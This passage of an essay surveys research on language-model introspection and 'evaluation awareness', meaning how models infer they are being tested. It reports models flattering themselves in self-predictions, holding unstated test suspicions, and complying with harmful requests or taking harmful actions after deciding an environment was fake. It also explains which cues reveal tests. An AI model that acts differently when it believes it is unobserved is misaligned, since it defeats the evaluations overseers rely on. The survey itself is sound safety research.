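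A vector that represents something like "risk" could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The behaviour and the description would then have a common cause, and the model would not have inferred either from the other. A control would be to ask the same model what a retired schoolteacher probably prefers. If it answered "risk" again, training would have made that answer more likely regardless of whom the question was about.

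Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest another explanation for the insecure code, which is that the pre-training text may already link such code with people's remarks about writing dangerous code. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) mentions evidence that self-descriptions get worse when a habit appears only after a particular trigger. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the ability unreliable in models not specifically trained for it.

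### Predicting itself

If a model has special access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than an equally well-informed outsider. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models about their own short replies. For example, a model was asked what the second character of its reply would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have said "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

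Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on facts of this kind about itself, and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Training GPT-4o on more examples hardly improved its predictions. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour better (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%).

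Fine-tuning GPT-4o on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the training data, then changed its behaviour. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The model would compute "Fuji", as it would if someone had really asked, and then find the second letter. People can do this too, when they go through a joke in their head to find out whether they would laugh. Simulation would explain why the models failed to predict details of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they had yet to write. But simulation is not abduction, because the model isn't explaining anything. It may be able to predict that it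 would say "Fuji" without being able to explain why.

Song and colleagues tested whether 21 open-weight models that had not been trained to predict themselves had special access to their own probabilities. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which of two words was a better continuation, and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave to those sentences or words. Similar models give similar probabilities, so the important test was whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than one would expect from this similarity.

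These results don't directly contradict Binder and colleagues', whose models were also poor at predicting themselves before fine-tuning. But Song and colleagues' control matters because the many differences between Llama and GPT-4o may partly explain why Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did. Binder and colleagues could test this by training a near-identical copy of Llama to predict the original.

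Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about behaviour that matters more in practice, such as giving in to a user's objections, breaking a company's rules or lying under pressure. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, and then asked it to predict the rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all. These were the averages over nine evaluations:

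| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

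The models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI in general. Leading models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not clearly better than smaller ones at describing themselves. Asking about "you" did consistently make the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

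Recitation would produce this pattern, and so would a general theory of AI assistants that the model applies to itself unchanged. But in some of the evaluations most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there was more to discover than a general theory would cover. Blandfort and Pawar also tested inference by showing models a record of their own past behaviour. This raised the correlation to 0.19, which suggests that the models inferred something from the evidence. Being the subject of the records gave them no advantage, since Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it read the same records as an outsider.

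Questions about what influences an answer come closest to self-explanation. Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage when models predicted whether they would change an answer after the user asked, "Are you sure?" *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. A model trained on facts about the other model judged claims about it as well as that model judged claims about itself.

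*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite. A model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, though models that don't write one also showed the advantage. However, the outside models came from different families, so the advantage may not require introspection. For example, a cautious model may explain most decisions, including other people's, by pointing to the risks, and that explanation will be right about itself more often than about a bolder model. Another contrary result comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways.

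### Noticing a planted thought

Predictions about behaviour test access to internal states only indirectly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed those states and asked about them. On Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspective awareness if its statement meets four conditions:

1. It is accurate.
2. It would change if the internal state changed. Trained self-description fails here.
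3. The influence of the state on the statement doesn't pass through the model's own earlier text. Inference from outputs fails here.
4. The model has registered something about the state before putting it into words.

The last condition is needed because a model can name a word as its thought simply because a researcher has made that word more likely. For example, a model pushed towards the word "love" and asked what it is thinking about may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love". Lindsey therefore told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. The thought was an activation pattern recorded from other text, such as text in capital letters.

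With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before the concept could have shown up in their writing, so they hadn't inferred it from their outputs. Lindsey stresses that the models still failed most of the time, and that details in their reports, such as how intense the thought felt, may be invented.

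Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to explaining one's own behaviour. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so inference from the text alone can't explain the difference.

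Here the model seems to use an internal state as evidence. It concludes that it meant to say "bread" because having had bread "in mind" would explain saying it. The conclusion is false, much like the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had rejected. An answer can therefore depend on both access to an internal state and abduction. A simpler mechanism could also produce this result, such as checking whether the word matches what the model was about to say.

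Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass the injection test just by noticing that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had seemed to detect injections, but they often reported one in these trials too. The models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart, even when manipulation through the text was one of the answer options. Singh and colleagues also cite Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models could detect an injection without being able to identify its content.

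This resembles the results with altered formal systems, where models noticed that a rule had changed but couldn't say which. It doesn't fully account for Lindsey's results, because the Claude models sometimes also named the concept, and Singh and colleagues couldn't test those models. But it makes an answer of "yes, I notice something" weak evidence of introspection.

Models can also report where a disturbance is. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them and asked which it was. The fully pre-trained base model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. However, a simple probe could find the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time very early in training, when the model's own answers were still no better than chance. Even in a network with random weights,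 a probe was right 37.2% of the time. The disturbance is evidently very easy to detect, so a model that reports it may not be able to report anything subtler, such as why it preferred one diagnosis to another.

### Telling the sources apart

Suppose a model has been giving one-line answers and the user asks why. The model replies that the user mentioned being in a hurry. A tester can check this by rerunning the conversation without the remark. If the answers get longer, the remark affected their length. But the model could have given the right explanation because developers trained it to say that it adapts to users, because it reread the conversation, or because it had access to what it was computing.

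Other changes can help to separate these sources. Here is what each would predict if it were the only one at work:

| What the tester does | Trained self-description | Inference from outputs | Access to internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the model's earlier replies with different ones | Same explanation | Explanation fits the new replies | Model disowns the new replies |
| Changes the activations but not the text | Same explanation | Same explanation | Explanation changes |
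| Asks an equally well-informed second model to explain the first one's behaviour | Equally accurate | Equally accurate | Less accurate |
| Retrains the model to behave differently, then asks before it has written anything | Describes the old behaviour | Has no outputs to go on, so can only guess | Describes the new behaviour |

No single row is enough on its own. The models that Betley and colleagues trained described their new behaviour, as the last row shows, but a common cause could have produced both the behaviour and the description. Changing the activations can put a word directly into the model's answer, as with "love". The second model should be as similar to the first as possible, for the reason Song and colleagues give.

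A learned association between hurried users and short answers would also make a model's explanation change with the text, so such a change isn't enough to show abduction. To distinguish the two, the user could add that their app cuts off every reply after the first line. That alone would explain the short answers, so a model that is inferring its explanation should become less confident that it was responding to the user's hurry. A model relying on the association need not become less confident, because the user is still in a hurry.

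## Inferring that it is being tested

A model that says "this looks like a test" has only the conversation to go on. It can't find out by introspection, because its weights are normally the same in a test as in ordinary use, and its computations differ only because the text it receives differs. It may have inferred a test as the best explanation of what it read, or it may have recognised a format that usually goes with tests. Researchers call both "evaluation awareness".

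*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early case from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that part of the material had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". This fits Peirce's schema well, since the material was surprising and either hypothesis would make it a matter of course. But people who find an absurd sentence in a long document often ask whether someone is checking that they read it, so the model may have repeated a familiar remark. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Over its training, the rate at which that model voiced such suspicions had risen from 20% to 80%. It could have become better at inferring that it was being tested, or just more likely to say that it was.

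### Sorting tests from ordinary conversations

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in 2025. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, puts the upper bound for people at about 0.92.

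Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with twelve newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. The models were answering a direct question about a finished transcript, so Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how well a model would notice, without being asked, that it was being tested.

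The scores don't show how the models sorted the transcripts, but Li and colleagues found that the models' ratings depended partly on which model had written the replies. In a comparison of ordinary coding conversations, every model rated those with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least like tests. The identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. Judging by the style of the replies is a shortcut, because the same model can appear in both tests and ordinary use.

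### Separating format from purpose

A more obvious shortcut is that tests look like tests. Many consist of multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, while people who want help tend to write loosely. Devbunova separated the two by crossing format with purpose, which gives four kinds of prompt. She then trained probes to tell tests from ordinary use by the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. One probe learned in the usual way, from benchmark questions and ordinary chats only. Another learned from all four kinds. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

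| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (school mathematics) | Test | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | Test | Free-form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real users' requests | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real users' requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

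The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Length can't explain the probe's classifications, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the chats. A formal tone can't explain them either, because the probe classified almost none of the requests as tests when they were rewritten in academic prose without the rigid structure.

The other probe's success suggests that the activations also contain information about purpose. But Devbunova tested it on further prompts from the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise the collections, for instance by the everyday subjects of the MuTual dialogues. She also used only one fairly small model, and the classifications came from the probe rather than from the model's own answers.

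Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models whether 500 of Needham's chat transcripts came from tests. People had scored 0.819 on these transcripts. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17. Letting models reason at length made no reliable difference, which is a little surprising if they were comparing explanations.

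Nayan and colleagues then tested 32 models on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had done fairly well on the transcripts, fell to about chance, from 0.676 to 0.508 and from 0.644 to 0.491 respectively. Both classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions correctly but almost none of the rewritten requests.

Even the score of 0.622 is poor evidence of inference, because it came from Gemma 3 1B, and models that small had scored near chance on the transcripts. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, far below chance, so something in these prompts can evidently move a score far in either direction even when the model doesn't recognize their purpose.

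However, the prompts may not contain enough information for anyone to infer the right answer. A line like "How was your trip?" counts as a test prompt if it comes from MuTual, but nobody could tell that from reading it. By contrast, no user ever typed the rewritten requests in that form, and Devbunova's rewriting added lettered options without giving any reason for them, so a careful person would also suspect a test. The results are good evidence that the models' earlier success depended largely on format, but a model that relies on format might still be inferring something from it.

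Nayan and colleagues also reworded a set of prompts neutrally, without changing what the prompts implied about testing, and 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate. This result is harder to reconcile with reasoning, because a neutral rewording should not change a conclusion reached by reasoning.

### A teacher's quiz

The format of a prompt is a clue like any other, so the important question is what a model does when it learns of another explanation for the format. Imagine a model for which 200 of every 1,000 conversations are tests. Multiple-choice questions appear in 80% of the tests and 10% of the ordinary conversations, which makes 160 tests and 80 ordinary conversations. The probability that a conversation with such a question is a test is therefore

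(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

Now the user adds, "I teach biology and I'm writing a quiz for Friday." Suppose this claim appears in 5% of each kind of conversation, which leaves 10 tests and 40 ordinary conversations. A teacher writing a quiz has as much reason to use lettered options as a tester does, so 80% of both groups contain a multiple-choice question, which is 8 tests and 32 ordinary conversations. The probability of a test is now 8 / 40, or 0.2, the same as at the start, because the quiz explains away the multiple-choice format just as the sprinkler explained away the wet lawn.

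The claim may also be evidence of a test, because testers invent users with jobs and deadlines to make tests realistic. If tests are twice as likely as ordinary conversations to include the claim, there are 16 tests to 32 ordinary conversations, and the probability of a test is 0.33.

A model that only matches formats would stay at 0.67, because the question still has four lettered options. It might even go higher, since "quiz" is associated with tests. But 0.67 would be correct if the model believed that tests were eight times as likely to include such a claim, because there would then be 64 tests to 32 ordinary conversations. The tester should therefore ask the model, in a separate conversation, how often it thinks testers make up a teacher.

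A drop in the probability isn't conclusive either, because the model may have learned that teachers are usually real users. To help rule this out, the user could give a less familiar explanation, such as "I'm painting these four answers on the doors of an escape room." Hardly any training text links escape rooms with ordinary use of a chatbot, but the doors would explain the four options. As a control, another copy of the model could read, "I'm painting the doors of an escape room." This sentence also mentions doors and an escape room but doesn't explain why the question has four answers, so it should lower the probability much less.

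Further details can make a test likely again, for example if the teacher's message ends with "Reply with one letter and nothing else." A script that marks thousands of answers needs that instruction, but a teacher checking a quiz would probably want to know why an answer is right. If half of the tests and one in twenty of the teachers include it, 4 of the 8 tests and 1.6 of the 32 ordinary conversations remain, and the probability of a test rises from 0.2 to 0.71. The quiz explains the options but not the instruction, so a model that is explaining the whole prompt should again infer that it is probably being tested.

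### The reasons models give

One could simply ask models why they think a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small models classify prompts and write out their reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B then sorted the reasons into categories. "Artificial details" here means things like made-up names and oversimplified text, and "purpose" means that the model worked out that someone wanted to assess its abilities:

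| Model | Artificial details | Format | Known benchmark | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smallest models match patterns and that the larger ones develop a deeper idea of evaluation. Reasons that cite a prompt's purpose look more like abduction, since what someone wants to find out can explain why they wrote the prompt as they did. But recognising a known benchmark is recall, and it became more common with model size at almost the same rate as those reasons did. The larger models seem to have more to retrieve and also to cite purpose more often.

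The figures describe the reasons the models wrote, and Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that these may not be what led to the models' answers. Earlier experiments with planted hints found that models often don't mention the hint that changed their answer. The instructions could also have shaped the reasons by telling the models to point out "specific structural or semantic evidence". A small model might mention the format because the prompt asked about structure. One could check a stated reason by removing the evidence it cites. If a model says the lettered options showed that it was being tested, removing them should change its answer or at least lower its confidence.

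### Suspicions that models don't state

Models can also register signs of a test without mentioning them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open-weight models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probes distinguished real chats from questions in MASK, an honesty test, with AUROCs above 0.7 for every model. The models then answered 1,000 MASK questions three times each, and GPT-5.4 detected no stated awareness of a test in at least 93.9% of each model's replies.

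If the models suspected a test but mentioned it only when the suspicion was strong, the probe's readings should have been most test-like on the prompts where they mentioned it. But the correlation between the readings and the replies' scores for mentioning a test stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and for most models it was no better than the correlation for a random direction in the activations. Nearly all the replies had the same score, though, so there was little variation to correlate.

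The probes may have picked up only a difference between kinds of text, which is a simpler explanation than the models secretly knowing they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues found that probes already separated tests from chats to some extent in base versions of the Olmo models, before they were trained as assistants. A base model has to distinguish exam questions from conversations to predict what comes next in either, and it can do this without representing itself as the one taking the exam.

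The leading models of 2026 more often say that they suspect a test, at least in Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

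Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its successor, gives a detailed example of an unstated suspicion. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, the model gave emotional support to a user who had become very dependent on it. It declined to make the user's major decisions and kept suggesting friends, family and a therapist. Although nobody had mentioned graders, a tool that translates activations into English produced phrases such as "reward-model scoring example" at several points. Much later, the model's written reasoning included a brief mention of the possibility that the whole conversation was a role-play or a consistency test.

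The suspicion was correct, and the model may have inferred it from something too neat about the user's story. But the tool's output could also have reflected the genre, because training contains many emotional conversations that someone wrote to score the replies. Running the tool on real conversations with dependent users would help distinguish these explanations. If it produced the same phrases there, they would be a label for the topic, not a conclusion about this user. The activations came from an early version of the model, and mostly from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how common such suspicions are.

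### More than two explanations

Most of these experiments offer a choice between a test and ordinary use. Real situations allow more explanations than that. Imagine that a user tells a model to delete all the customer records of a company called Example Ltd. The name is suspicious, and at least five hypotheses would account for it:

- A tester wants to see whether the model will do something destructive.
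- The model is in training, and a grader will score what it does.
- The user is playing out a story.
- A programmer is trying out new software on dummy records.
- The user copied the instruction from a manual and forgot to replace the name.

A model that considers only the first possibility will be too confident that it is in a test, for the reason van Fraassen gave. Asking it "test or real use?" won't reveal this mistake, because a model that had considered all five possibilities would also have to give one of those two answers. It is also unclear which answer would be correct for the programmer's trial.

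Li and colleagues ran into this problem with one of Needham's questions, which assumed that ordinary use always involves a person. They dropped it because it misclassified automated traffic, such as a program that sends emails to a model for sorting. The wording of the remaining questions still mattered a great deal. On two benchmarks of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but it usually did when asked about the conversation's origin. Both answers can be reasonable. For example, a benchmark may reuse a bug report that a programmer wrote because the software was broken, so the task has a practical purpose even though the transcript comes from a test.

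Training is the most important hypothesis that the usual choice between testing and real use leaves out. During reinforcement learning, the model is not serving a user, but something is scoring its answers. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader during training when the prompt had not. At the start of reinforcement learning, it did so in most of the longer agentic coding tasks. By the end, it did so in only around 5% of the tasks designed to shape its values and conduct.

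These remarks are true, but that is weak evidence of inference. Every task in reinforcement learning has some way of scoring the answer, so a model that mentioned a grader every time would always be right. The remarks would be stronger evidence if the model stopped making them when it began to serve real users. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found that grader awareness was lower in deployment settings, which suggests that the model was responding to something about its situation, though this could again be the format of the tasks.

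A better question would be open-ended, such as "What are the possible explanations for this conversation, and how likely is each?" The model should consider dummy data more likely if the user mentions that the software goes live next week, and a story more likely if the previous message began "Chapter two". It could also ask, as a sensible employee would, whether Example Ltd is the company's real name.

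### Whether the conclusion changes what the model does

People who realise they are being tested often behave differently, and developers worry that models will too. A change in behaviour would be evidence that a model's remark about a test is more than a stock phrase. But the effect of inferring a test is hard to isolate, because the clues that suggest a test can affect behaviour directly.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Believing that they were being tested could explain the first drop but not the second. More likely, both introductions made the models more cautious by implying that the answer mattered. The grader prompt also can't show that a model inferred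 it was being tested, because the prompt mentioned the grader.

The better a model was at recognising tests among Needham's transcripts, the less such introductions affected its response to harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79). This held after Nayan and colleagues controlled for model size. Being able to recognise a test may make a model harder to sway, but more thorough training could also have produced both abilities independently.

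Anthropic reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5. In its analysis of Mythos 5.1, the same conclusion went with opposite actions, which suggests why a general effect might be hard to find. In some transcripts, the model seemed to represent the situation as a test without saying so, and it behaved well. In others, it seemed to think that the environment was fake and that the test was whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. A model may see no harm in complying if it believes nothing is real, or be especially careful if it expects to be graded. Predicting its behaviour therefore requires knowing both whether it thinks it is being tested and what it thinks follows from that.

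Acting on the conclusion can also be a mistake even when the inference was sound. At a probability of 0.67, there is still a one-in-three chance that the customer records are real. Anthropic's audits now measure how often models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that their situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did this significantly less often than Mythos 5.

A model's goals can also influence its conclusions. Anthropic warns that a model may reason itself into believing that part of its environment is simulated because this suits the task, and reach a different conclusion when the task changes. That would be a failure of abduction even if the model listed and weighed several hypotheses, because the convenience of a hypothesis is not evidence for it.

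To test whether a model's belief that it is in a simulation is wishful thinking, one could give it clues that its environment might be simulated and a task it can complete only by opening files it has been told to leave alone. Another copy of the model, with no task to complete, would read the transcript up to that point. Both copies would have the same evidence, so if the one with the task consistently gave the simulation a higher probability, the difference must come from its stake in the answer. Comparing this task with one that needs only permitted files would be less fair, because testers often use forbidden files as traps, which makes the files themselves some evidence of a test.
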